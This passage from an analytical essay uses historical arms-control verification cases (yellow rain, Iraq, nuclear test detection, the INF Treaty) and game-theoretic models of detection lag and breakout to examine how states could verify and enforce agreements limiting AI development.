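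Matthew Meselson, the biologist who later mapped the Sverdlovsk victims, examined the yellow spots with the bee expert Thomas Seeley and others. The spots were full of pollen that had lost its protein, as though it had been digested. The team concluded that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which leave their nests in swarms to defecate. In 1984, while working in Thailand, they were caught in a shower of these droppings. British government scientists found no toxins in their own samples, and a US Army laboratory found none in most of its samples.

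The American case did not account for the false-alarm rate. If bees often leave yellow spots on leaves where nobody has attacked, the spots are almost no evidence of an attack. The testimony and the samples were not independent either, because many of the samples came from refugees who believed the spots were poison. Investigators never found a bomb or shell containing the toxins.

Many scientists regard the charge as mistaken, but the US government has never withdrawn it. Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer reviewed declassified records in 2007 and argued that some attacks with a chemical or toxin agent probably took place. Even if bees explain the spots, they may not explain every illness. But by the time anyone studied the bees, the interviews were years old and nobody could repeat them under better conditions.

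### Iraq before 2003

Iraq produced two opposite failures. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, which were designed mainly to check the sites a state had declared. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then greatly strengthened inspections, and intelligence analysts became much more willing to assume that Iraq was hiding something.

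In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Much of the biological case came from an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who described laboratories mounted on trucks. His story reached American analysts in nearly 100 reports. When Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, he cited four sources for the mobile laboratories. One was Curveball, and American intelligence had already labelled another a fabricator. A presidential commission found in 2005 that the judgement about biological weapons had depended almost entirely on Curveball, who had invented his account.

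Four independent alarms with the error rates used above would raise a 5% suspicion to 99.9%. If all four alarms repeated a single source, they would raise it only to 39%.

Analysts also gave too little weight to inspections that found nothing. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections before the invasion in March 2003. They found some missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. Suppose an analyst was 80% sure that Iraq had such stocks and thought inspectors had a 70% chance of finding them. After they found none, the analyst should have been only 55% sure. An analyst who put the inspectors' chance at 10%, because Iraq was good at hiding things, would still have been 78% sure, and one who expected perfect concealment would have stayed at 80%.

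After the war, American investigators found no such stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had made itself hard to believe by lying to inspectors for years and keeping poor records of the destruction. It also had some interest in leaving its enemy Iran unsure whether it still had the weapons. A government accused of secret AI work might also look guilty because it was protecting other secrets.

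### Small nuclear tests

Large underground nuclear tests are easy to detect, but a small one can resemble an earthquake or a mine blast. This ambiguity led to the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not findings by technical experts.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose seismographs record 50 unidentifiable tremors a year in the Soviet Union, and inspectors choose among them at random. If one of them is a secret test, three inspections have a 6% chance of reaching it and seven have a 14% chance. If ten are secret tests, the chances of reaching at least one are 50% and 81%. Whether three inspections were enough therefore depended on how many tests a cheating government would need and how much one discovery would harm it, neither of which seismologists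 could determine.

A state can also muffle a test by setting it off inside a large underground cavity, a method known as *decoupling*. According to a 2012 US National Academies study cited in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), the largest recorded reduction in apparent yield was a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and the expected reduction in hard rock is only a factor of 20 to 40. Hiding an explosion equal to about 1,000 tonnes of TNT takes a cavity some 20 metres in radius, according to *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026). That means removing over 33,000 cubic metres of material unseen, and radioactive gas may still leak through cracks.

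The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion but does not define one. The United States reads the ban as "zero yield", meaning no self-sustaining chain reaction. In 2019, a group of senior experts convened by the treaty's organisation stated that all signatories share this understanding (CTBTO, 2019). Rodgers and Bermudez object in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that there is no agreed definition and that the boundary is technically hard to draw. Experiments that stay just below a self-sustaining reaction are lawful (TWZ, *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*), and those that go slightly over are violations, but the two would look the same from a distance.

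### The event of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. Liang calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated the treaty. China denied the charge and called it a pretext for the United States to resume testing. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that America would test "on an equal basis" with others, so the United States had an interest in making the charge. The State Department's compliance report of April 2025 had not mentioned any such test, according to TWZ. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) noted that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the test as of 17 February.

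The treaty's global sensor network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb, according to CTBTO (2026). The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, first said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Then Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, published an exact time, 9:18 GMT, and a magnitude of 2.75. In a further statement the same day, Floyd reported two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at about that time (CTBTO, 2026). They were far too weak for the data to show their cause. The published coordinates are about 60 kilometres apart, though weak signals give only rough locations.

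Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that the event was anything but a single explosion. In NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian monitoring organisation, agreed that the mix of seismic waves was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak, he had data from only one station, and a natural event could not be ruled out. NORSAR would neither confirm nor refute the charge.

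Mines also use explosives, so even certainty that the event was an explosion would not have settled the matter. Kitov reprocessed three days of data from a wide region around the test site, using a method that detects events too faint for routine analysis, and found 30 small events, 12 of them on 22 June. Their timing suggests that most came from open-pit mining and other industry. Analysts have not reviewed these automatic detections, but the results show that small tremors are common in the region. Anyone who searched the records for a given day would probably find one.

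Finding a tremor at a given minute is much less likely. Kitov's method found 20 events in the busiest nine hours of the three days, about one every 80 minutes, so the chance of a coincidence in any particular minute is around 1%. If American officials learned the time from a spy or an intercepted message and then found a tremor at that minute, the two pieces of evidence would strongly support each other. If they found the tremor first and took the time from it, they have only one piece of evidence. They have not said publicly which came first.

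Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of one tunnel area from March and from three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. But they note that the site is large and that a test might leave nothing to see. They also raise the possibility of an accident. In 1957, an American safety test that should have produced almost no nuclear yield produced 500 tonnes.

The local geology affects how serious a violation would have been. If the signal looked like an ordinary explosion of 5 tonnes, decoupling could have hidden a test of 100 to 200 tonnes in hard rock, or up to 350 tonnes in salt. According to the 2012 study, tests below 100 tonnes are useful mainly for safety and for simple low-yield weapons, while larger ones can help improve warhead designs. Rodgers and Bermudez describe the site as built into a salt lake and well suited to decoupling. But Liang reports that China's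 past tests there were in granite and other rock, which would make the lower figures more plausible.

The treaty provides for on-site inspections that could address such a dispute, but only after it enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications, including those of the United States and China. In September the two governments were holding confidential talks on the suspected tests, according to a Wall Street Journal story quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). On 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to recognise small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that Washington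 was pressing for each side to visit the other's nuclear sites. Such visits could make the next alarm easier to interpret, but they are less likely to establish what happened in 2020.

A monitoring body can sometimes dismiss a false alarm with confidence. According to the Kurdish outlet Rudaw, Floyd rejected social media claims that two tremors in Iran in late 2024 were secret nuclear tests. The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Baker found no known major failure by the strongest system of each kind in nuclear arms control, though a test too small to detect would not appear in the record.

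### How much certainty is enough

Governments often promise to accept only "adequate" verification. In *The Politics of Verification* (1999), the political scientist Nancy Gallagher showed that nearly everyone in the American debates agreed that arms control should be verifiable, but they disagreed about how much verification was enough. Their answers followed their views of the Soviet Union and of arms control itself. Daley, who draws on this history, accepts that instruments limit what a government can detect. Within those limits, politicians decide how much risk to tolerate.

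Two officials can reason correctly from the same alarm and still disagree. Suppose the alarm catches 60% of violations and sounds falsely in 5% of innocent cases. After it sounds, an official who had put the chance of cheating at 30% should raise it to 84%, while one who had put it at 1% should raise it to 11%. Even if they agree on the chance of cheating, they may weigh mistakes differently. An official who thinks missing a violation is nine times as bad as a wrongful accusation should act at anything above 10%, while one who thinks the two equally bad should wait for 50%, so at 39% only the first should act.

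Opponents of an agreement can also use real doubts to argue against it. Decoupling, which muffles a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, is physically possible. Opponents of a test ban could assume ideal geology and a perfect cavity, then insist that any remaining chance of evasion was enough reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and contain the gas. In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the test-ban treaty by 51 votes to 48, with doubts about verification among the main objections. Sensors have improved greatly since then, but the Senate has not approved the treaty.

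Daley expects the same arguments over limits on AI training, including "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". Critics could always describe a smaller cluster, or a run split among more companies, that inspectors might miss, and supporters could dismiss a real gap as a pretext. Daley proposes that both sides agree in advance which evasions to test for, have independent teams repeat the tests, and publish the results with their margins of error. If publishing the details would help someone cheat, a panel that both governments trust could see them and release only its conclusions.

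The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing monitoring methods before they became part of the test-ban treaty. AI developers could not wait that long, but two governments could run a year-long trial in declared data centres, with no penalties, and count how often the alarm sounds when nobody is cheating. They could also stage secret violations to measure how many the inspectors catch. This would give them estimates of p and q before either had reason to accuse the other.

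Another possibility is to forbid only what can be reliably detected. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that, if Washington insists on testing, the powers could permit and monitor very small nuclear tests, perhaps below 500 tonnes, and forbid anything larger. Sensors could reliably identify violations of this rule, but it would abandon the total ban on testing and allow some useful weapons work. An AI agreement could likewise forbid only training runs large enough for inspectors to find. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage a party could do with smaller runs.

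## Finding a violation in time to answer it

Even monitoring that never errs can detect a violation too late. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a cheat's payoff fell from 4 a year to 1 once its rival found out and started racing too. This drop assumed that the two then raced as equals. If the cheat keeps part of its lead, the punishment hurts less and may not deter cheating, even though discovery is certain.

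Suppose again that a payoff next year is worth 0.9 times the same payoff now, so complying for ever is worth 30. If the rival always discovers cheating after one year, the cheat gets 4 in that year and x in every later year, which is worth 4 + 9x in total. Cheating is then better than complying if x is more than 2.89. If discovery takes five years, the threshold falls to 2.31.

### A lead that outlasts the punishment

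In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) calculate how long a delay two rivals can tolerate. Their model describes profit-maximising firms, but they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Each firm chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster may occur that ends both firms' profits. The chance of this per unit of time is called the hazard. If both firms advance at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, they run no risk. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The firm discounts future profit at rate r.

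Each firm keeps a new model internal for a time L before releasing it. The model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after release. A firm that secretly speeds up therefore always reveals itself after L. By then it has gained a lead of L(1 − g), which its rival cannot close because neither firm can exceed full speed.

Take a constant hazard of 0.15, with r = 0.3, α = 0.4, β = 0.2 and g = 0.5. Pacing for ever is then worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 5 times a firm's initial profit. The value of secretly racing has two parts, one from before the rival's response reaches the market and one from after:

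(1 − e^(−0.15L))/0.15 + 4e^(−0.15L) = 6.67 − 2.67e^(−0.15L)

This is 4 when there is no lag, so nobody cheats. It reaches 5 when the lag L is ln(1.6)/0.15, or about 3.1 units of time, and pacing fails at any longer lag. At that lag, the cheater runs a 37.5% risk of disaster before its rival's response reaches the market. If both survive, the cheater's lasting lead makes its profits over a third higher than if the two were level.

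The tolerable delay depends heavily on how dangerous racing is. The next table changes only the hazard.

| Hazard per unit of time | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | None |
| 0.12 | 1.1 |
| 0.15 | 3.1 |
| 0.18 | 7.1 |
| 0.20 or more | Any |

Fudenberg and Koh prove that such a model always has these three ranges. When the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so even very quick detection cannot sustain pacing. When the hazard is at least (1 − g)α, a firm loses by speeding up even if its rival never responds, so detection is unnecessary. The threat of a race matters only when the hazard is between these two values, and it sustains pacing only if the lag is short enough. Both firms racing is also a stable outcome at every lag, so quick detection makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

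How many years the 3.1 represents depends on how heavily firms discount future profit. It would mean about three years if they discounted profit at 30% a year, and less if they were more impatient. The model also fits governments imperfectly. A firm has to release a model to profit from it, which gives the secret away, whereas a government could use a hidden system for years to break codes or design weapons. But a government that also counted its citizens' lives would have more reason to hold back than the firms in the model, which care only about their own profits.

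For companies, Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow progress on internal models. A rival would then learn of a sprint while it was happening rather than when the product came out.

### When faster news delays a halt

Governments also need to know when a rival has stopped, but getting this information sooner can do harm. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a companion model in which each of two firms can permanently stop development. The danger comes only from advancing the technology, so it ends when both have stopped. Each firm learns after a random delay that the other has stopped, but not when it stopped. Each also fears that the other may be a fanatic that never stops.

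The table applies their formulas to their main example, in which racing is extremely dangerous. Each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Payoffs are multiples of current profit.

| Average delay of news | Stop now, if a willing rival also stops now | Race until news that the rival has stopped | Stop first, if a willing rival waits for news | Race for ever, if the rival does too |
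|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When news is slow, a firm that expects a willing rival to stop at once should stop too, because waiting for proof means racing for a long time against a firm that may already have stopped. When the average delay falls to 1, waiting becomes better. But a willing rival also waits, so no news of a stop ever comes. Neither firm wants to stop first, because stopping first is worth 1.07 and racing forever is worth 1.18, so both race until disaster strikes. When the delay falls to 0.5, stopping first becomes slightly better than racing forever, because a willing rival soon learns of the stop and follows.

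In this example, joint early stopping fails when the average delay falls below about 2.3, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only below about 0.56. Even then, the recovery is partial. At a delay of 0.5, Fudenberg and Koh can guarantee only that two willing firms have at most a 90% chance of racing for ever. With instant news, the limit is 30%.

The harm comes from letting each side choose when to stop. Two governments could avoid some of it by halting in matched steps, such as by switching off equal batches of chips on the same day while inspectors from both sides watch. Neither side would then gain by waiting for the other. This is an inference, since the model includes no treaty or inspectors. The model also assumes that a firm can never restart after stopping, which fits dismantling a data centre better than pausing a training run.

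### How much monitoring two countries would pay for

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause AI development, one of them six months behind the other. Either can secretly resume. If inspectors find the secret programme in time, the other country restarts its own and the two race. If not, the violator gets a breakout. In the main example, each country's payoffs are:

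| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| A breakout that the rival does not answer | 3.2 |
| Both comply | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| Waiting while the rival breaks out | 0.6 |

Suppose inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of m a month. The chance that it stays hidden for the whole response window of w months is e^(−mw). A country should comply if 2.5 is at least as good as the gamble of cheating:

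2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw))

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides gives 1.5 ≥ 2.2e^(−mw). Taking logarithms then gives the general condition for deterrence:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(breakout − race)/(comply − race)]

Here ξ measures how tempting a breakout is, and equals ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. If the window halves, inspectors must discover programmes twice as fast.

Monitoring also costs money, which limits how much of it the countries will accept. In the example, each country pays 27m. A country will join only if 2.5 − 27m is at least the 1.0 it would get from an open race, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556 a month. Deterrence and consent are both possible only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

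At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret, so inspectors have a 12-month window to find a violation. To deter cheating, they need to average only 0.032 discoveries a month, or one every 31 months. At that rate, they would catch 32% of secret programmes in time, which is enough because a cheat gains only 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails.

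But the other 68% of attempted breakouts would succeed. This level of monitoring would deter only a government that sees the payoffs as Gan does. One that values a breakout slightly more would attempt it and probably succeed. Even the most monitoring that either country would pay for, 0.056 discoveries a month, would let 51% of attempts succeed. Cutting that to 10% would take 0.19 discoveries a month, about three and a half times as many. A government that wants to protect itself from a determined rival, not just deter a calculating one, therefore needs much better monitoring than the deterrence condition implies.

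### A window that shrinks during the pause

In Gan's example, both countries keep building data centres during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months. The gap between their best models stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips and so closes the gap faster.

| Month of the pause | Time needed to catch up in secret | Discoveries a month needed to deter | Payoff from complying, after monitoring costs |
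|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the catch-up time is shorter than the critical window. Inspectors could still deter cheating, but the inspections needed would leave both countries worse off than an open race, so neither would renew the agreement. Outsiders comparing the two countries' models would see no change.

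A fixed standard for detection therefore becomes unsafe. Inspectors who need ten months to find a programme are fast enough at the start of the pause, but if the programme starts in month 12, they find it after the violator has overtaken its rival. Nuclear inspectors have long based their detection targets on how long a violator would need to make a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month if the material is ready for use in a bomb, but allows about a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work.

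The 18.9 months is not a forecast, because most of what produces it is assumed. Gan chose the payoffs, the cost of monitoring, the growth of compute and a fixed 12-month window for catching the leader. The six-month gap and the 12-month initial catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. The date moves a long way when these inputs change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can work |
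|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55% of the control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| The leader's window also shrinks, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never works |
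| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |

The value of a breakout matters at least as much, and Gan acknowledges that the national values behind it are not based on evidence. With the other payoffs unchanged, raising the value of a breakout from 3.2 to 3.92 would rule out an agreement from the first day, and that is a small increase for something that some governments describe as control of the future.

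Closer rivals also have less time to find a violation and answer it. The follower in the main example gets 81% of its initial progress by copying the leader. Copying slows as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month gap. A follower that had the leader's compute and relied on its own research would need only 4.4 months.

Gan also tries the much higher risks of the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. With these risks, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before that, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather be overtaken than restart, and the follower knows it. Safety research during the first six months lowers the risk of a race enough to make the leader's threat to restart believable.

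Two larger assumptions in the model call for caution. First, it treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. Yet in Gan's simulation of a follower that cheats from the first day, the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. The shrinking window would matter so much only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, for instance in a war. Second, the model assumes that every finding is true and public, so it leaves out false alarms.

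In the model, the window shrinks only because compute keeps growing. An agreement that also froze each country's stock of chips would keep the window at 12 months, although in practice secret improvements in algorithms could still shorten it. If Gan's numbers are roughly right, Plan A, whose pause would last five years, would need a similar freeze or much cheaper monitoring.

### When nobody knows how old the programme is

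Inspectors who cannot date a programme cannot tell whether they found it within the response window.

If inspectors discover secret programmes at a constant rate of m per month, whatever the programme's age, the chance that a programme is older than t months when they find it is e^(−mt). With m at 0.1, the average age at discovery is 10 months, and one programme in twenty is older than 30 months. About 42% would be older than the 8.61 months that Gan's follower needs at month 12 of the pause, so inspectors would find them too late.

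| Discoveries a month | Average age when found | Found too late, 12-month window | Found too late, 8.61-month window | Found too late, 5.74-month window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 months | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 10 months | 30% | 42% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 5 months | 9% | 18% | 32% |
| 0.35 | 2.9 months | 1.5% | 5% | 13% |

These figures are only illustrative. Nobody knows the real discovery rate for hidden AI programmes, and 0.1 a month is nearly twice the rate either country would pay for in Gan's example. The table also leaves out the time needed to respond. If restarting took two months, the 42% would become 52%.

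A constant rate is probably too optimistic as well, because some programmes are much better hidden than others. Suppose inspectors discover the careless half of programmes at a rate of 0.19 a month and the careful half at 0.01. The average rate is still 0.1, but 37% of programmes would be older than 30 months when found, instead of 5%. However, a programme may stay hidden that long because it is small, in which case it may have achieved little.

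A government that discovers a banned programme but cannot date it does not know whether it still has time to respond. If the programme is three months old, the government has time to restart its own work and stay ahead, but if it is two years old, the rival may already have a system that makes a restart pointless or provocative. The programme's size is a poor guide to its age, since a large cluster may be new and a small one may have run for years.

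Inspectors can narrow down when a violation began without finding the exact date. If a chip left the factory in March, any training done on it began in March or later. Sealed electricity meters can show when a building began to draw heavy power. The most useful evidence is a reliable earlier check. If inspectors searched a site six months ago and would certainly have noticed a forbidden programme, any programme they find there now is less than six months old. For declared data centres, the agreement could therefore require the interval between thorough inspections plus the time needed to respond to be shorter than the catch-up time. With a catch-up time of 8.61 months and a two-month restart, that means inspecting at least every six and a half months, and more often as the catch-up time shrinks.

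This does not help with a site that nobody knew about. For such a site, a government may have to rely on purchase records, defectors and any surviving files.

### Eleven years from suspicion to the end of a treaty

The dispute over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, whose dates are fairly well known, shows how much time can pass after the first warning of a violation. The 1987 treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its on-site inspections ended in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of secretly developing such a missile, the 9M729.

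| Date | Event | Time since the first suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Russia probably begins secret development | – |
| 2007 or 2008 | First flight tests | – |
| 2008 | American officials notice activity that worries them | 0 |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration begins to inform members of Congress | 3 years |
| 2013 | The United States raises the matter with Russia | 5 years |
| July 2014 | The United States accuses Russia in public | 6 years |
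| 2015 | Russia has completed its flight tests | 7 years |
| December 2016 | Russia apparently deploys the missile | 8 years |
| 2 February 2019 | Both countries suspend the treaty | Nearly 11 years |
| 2 August 2019 | The treaty lapses | 11 years |

Most of these dates come from American officials and press reports collected in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Even the date of the first test is uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* (2014) puts it in 2007, while DW's *Russia's controversial 9M729 missile system* cites a New York Times report that testing began as early as 2008. Russia denies any violation.

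*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a statement to the press in late 2018, gives the American account of how Russia hid the missile. The treaty allowed tests beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia first tested the 9M729 that way, then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher, but over less than 500 kilometres. Each test looked lawful by itself, and only someone who knew that both involved the same missile could see that Russia had a mobile weapon with a forbidden range.

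According to Coats, Russia responded to the American complaints by denying everything and asking for details that might reveal how the United States knew. It did not admit that the missile existed until Washington published its name in late 2017. Russia then said that the missile was an improved version of a permitted one and had flown less than 480 kilometres at its maximum range. In January 2019, it displayed the missile's canister to foreign officers and reporters. American officials stayed away because a canister on the ground does not show how far a missile can fly.

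The United States therefore had its first suspicion within about a year of the first test, perhaps less. Most of the delay came afterwards, while officials gathered evidence, argued over it, protected their sources and tried diplomacy. A designer who measures only how quickly sensors detect a violation will miss this later delay. In Gan's model, the window has to cover both discovering the violation and deciding to restart, and each extra month of hesitation shortens the agreement by about four months.

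As with Soviet biological weapons, the United States could respond slowly because the violation did it little harm. In early 2017 James Mattis, the nominee for US defence secretary, told senators that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage", according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States had other ways to strike the same targets. A process that took six years to reach a public accusation would be useless against a secret AI programme that could gain a decisive lead in nine months.

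### How quickly the window could close today

Evidence suggests that AI programmes can gain a lot in a few months. METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the working time a skilled human would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length now doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software-related tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

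At that pace, task length would nearly quadruple during Gan's critical window of 6.89 months. In the illustration above, inspectors took 10 months to find the secret programme. A programme that kept up would grow about sevenfold on this measure in that time. A small hidden cluster would probably progress more slowly, and task length does not measure military power. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds a clear acceleration since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but its evidence comes largely from programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. Progress may be slower in other fields.

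Progress inside companies may be speeding up too. METR studied Anthropic with unusually deep access in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the increase.

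If a covert programme also moved twice as fast, the 8.61-month window would shrink to about 4.3 months. Inspectors who made 0.1 discoveries a month would then find 65% of programmes too late, not 42%. Gan tested a slower overall pace of development and found that it had hardly any effect on when the agreement failed, but that test kept the initial catch-up time at 12 months. The time an inspector has depends on how fast a violator can close the gap, and a general acceleration makes an agreement fail sooner only if the violator also speeds up.

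Outsiders also see progress late, because a company may use its best model internally for months before releasing it. This is the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's first model. Outside evaluators can shorten it, as when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But the arrangement was voluntary, and any company could have withdrawn without the public learning of it. There seems to be no reliable public figure for how many months internal models are ahead of released ones, so nobody can yet check whether the lag is short enough for pacing to hold.

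Even evaluators with good access may be unable to tell others what they saw. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it disclosed the cuts. A trusted evaluator's conclusion may be enough between companies in one country, but a rival government deciding whether to restart its own programme would have to act on the conclusion without examining the evidence, or spend part of the time it has to respond looking for its own.

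## Responding to a late or doubtful finding

A government may cheat even if it expects to be caught, because it may also expect the other side to do little about it. The American strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem in "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, while governments were arguing about how well instruments could detect secret nuclear tests. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) had already sorted the possible consequences of a detected violation into four kinds: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further.

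According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé expected little from world opinion because the public soon forgets. The injured government may also not want a confrontation to endanger its other policies. Iklé also considered restoring the earlier situation a weak deterrent, since a violator gains if the response fails and otherwise ends up roughly where it would have been anyway.

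With the payoffs used above, a one-in-three chance of a timely response is enough to deter a violator. If the violator cares little for the agreement and complying is worth only 1.2, the chance has to be 93%. A punishment that lowered the violator's payoff from 1 to −2 when the other side responds would cut the required chance to 47%. But punishment also burdens the side that imposes it. Iklé thought a government must show that it is ready for a "double sacrifice" of higher defence spending and the risk of a faster arms race.

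Forty years later, Roberts found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without a change of regime. One reason is that violations often threaten only the neighbours. Middle Eastern countries took little interest in North Korea's nuclear breach, and East Asian countries took little interest in Iraq's. Many allies also distrusted American evidence after the yellow rain affair, although Roberts adds that disputing evidence is more convenient than helping to punish a violator.

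### Five responses

The table compares the main responses as they might apply to a covert AI programme.

| Response | Evidence it needs | Speed | Can a government undo it after a false alarm? | Does it remove the violator's lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation and extra inspection | A reasonable doubt | Days to months | Yes | No, but it may show how large the lead is |
| Suspended benefits, such as chip sales | A probable breach, shown to the countries that must join in | Months or years to hurt | Mostly | No, but it may slow the violator |
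| A matching right to resume work | A probable breach and an estimate of its size | Weeks or months, depending on preparation | Partly, since nobody can unlearn new methods | Only if the restart is fast enough |
| Full withdrawal | Strong evidence of a serious breach | Often months of notice | Hardly | Not by itself |
| Sabotage or force | Near certainty, and the location | Hours, after long preparation | No | Perhaps for a time, unless copies survive |

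**Consultation** takes little effort, but a violator can use it to gain time. One US defence secretary called the Standing Consultative Commission "a diplomatic carpet" under which officials kept sweeping Soviet violations. A deadline would help, because a government that misses it gives the other side some further evidence of a violation.

**Suspending benefits** works only if the violator values the benefits and cannot get them elsewhere. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to bring North Korea to the 1994 agreement that froze its plutonium programme, but North Korea still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. A ban on chip sales would do much less harm to a country that makes its own AI chips than to one that imports them.

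**A matching right** lets the injured side respond without ending the agreement. The London naval treaty of 1936 limited battleships to 35,000 tons, but an escalator clause let members build larger ones if another country did so. Japan had walked out of the negotiations and refused to reveal its plans. In June 1938 Britain, France and the United States raised their limit to 45,000 tons without proof that Japan was building larger ships. The new limit was still too low to match the *Yamato*, which Japan had already begun and which displaced more than 60,000 tons.

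An AI agreement could treat unexplained secrecy the same way, but it would also involve guessing. If nobody knows when a covert programme began, a response based on the latest plausible start date may leave the violator ahead, while one based on the earliest may start the race the agreement was meant to prevent. The injured side could reduce this risk by resuming restricted work in stages, with a limit on each stage until inspectors learn more.

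Matching a violation in kind also requires that the injured side wants what it gave up. As Roberts notes, the United States was never going to rebuild its biological arsenal in response to Russia keeping one. Governments would be much more willing to restart AI development. That makes the threat to restart more believable, but it also makes it easier to use a doubtful alarm as an excuse for restarting.

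**Withdrawal** frees both the injured side and the violator from all of the treaty's limits. If inspections end as well, the injured government loses its best source of information about the programme it fears.

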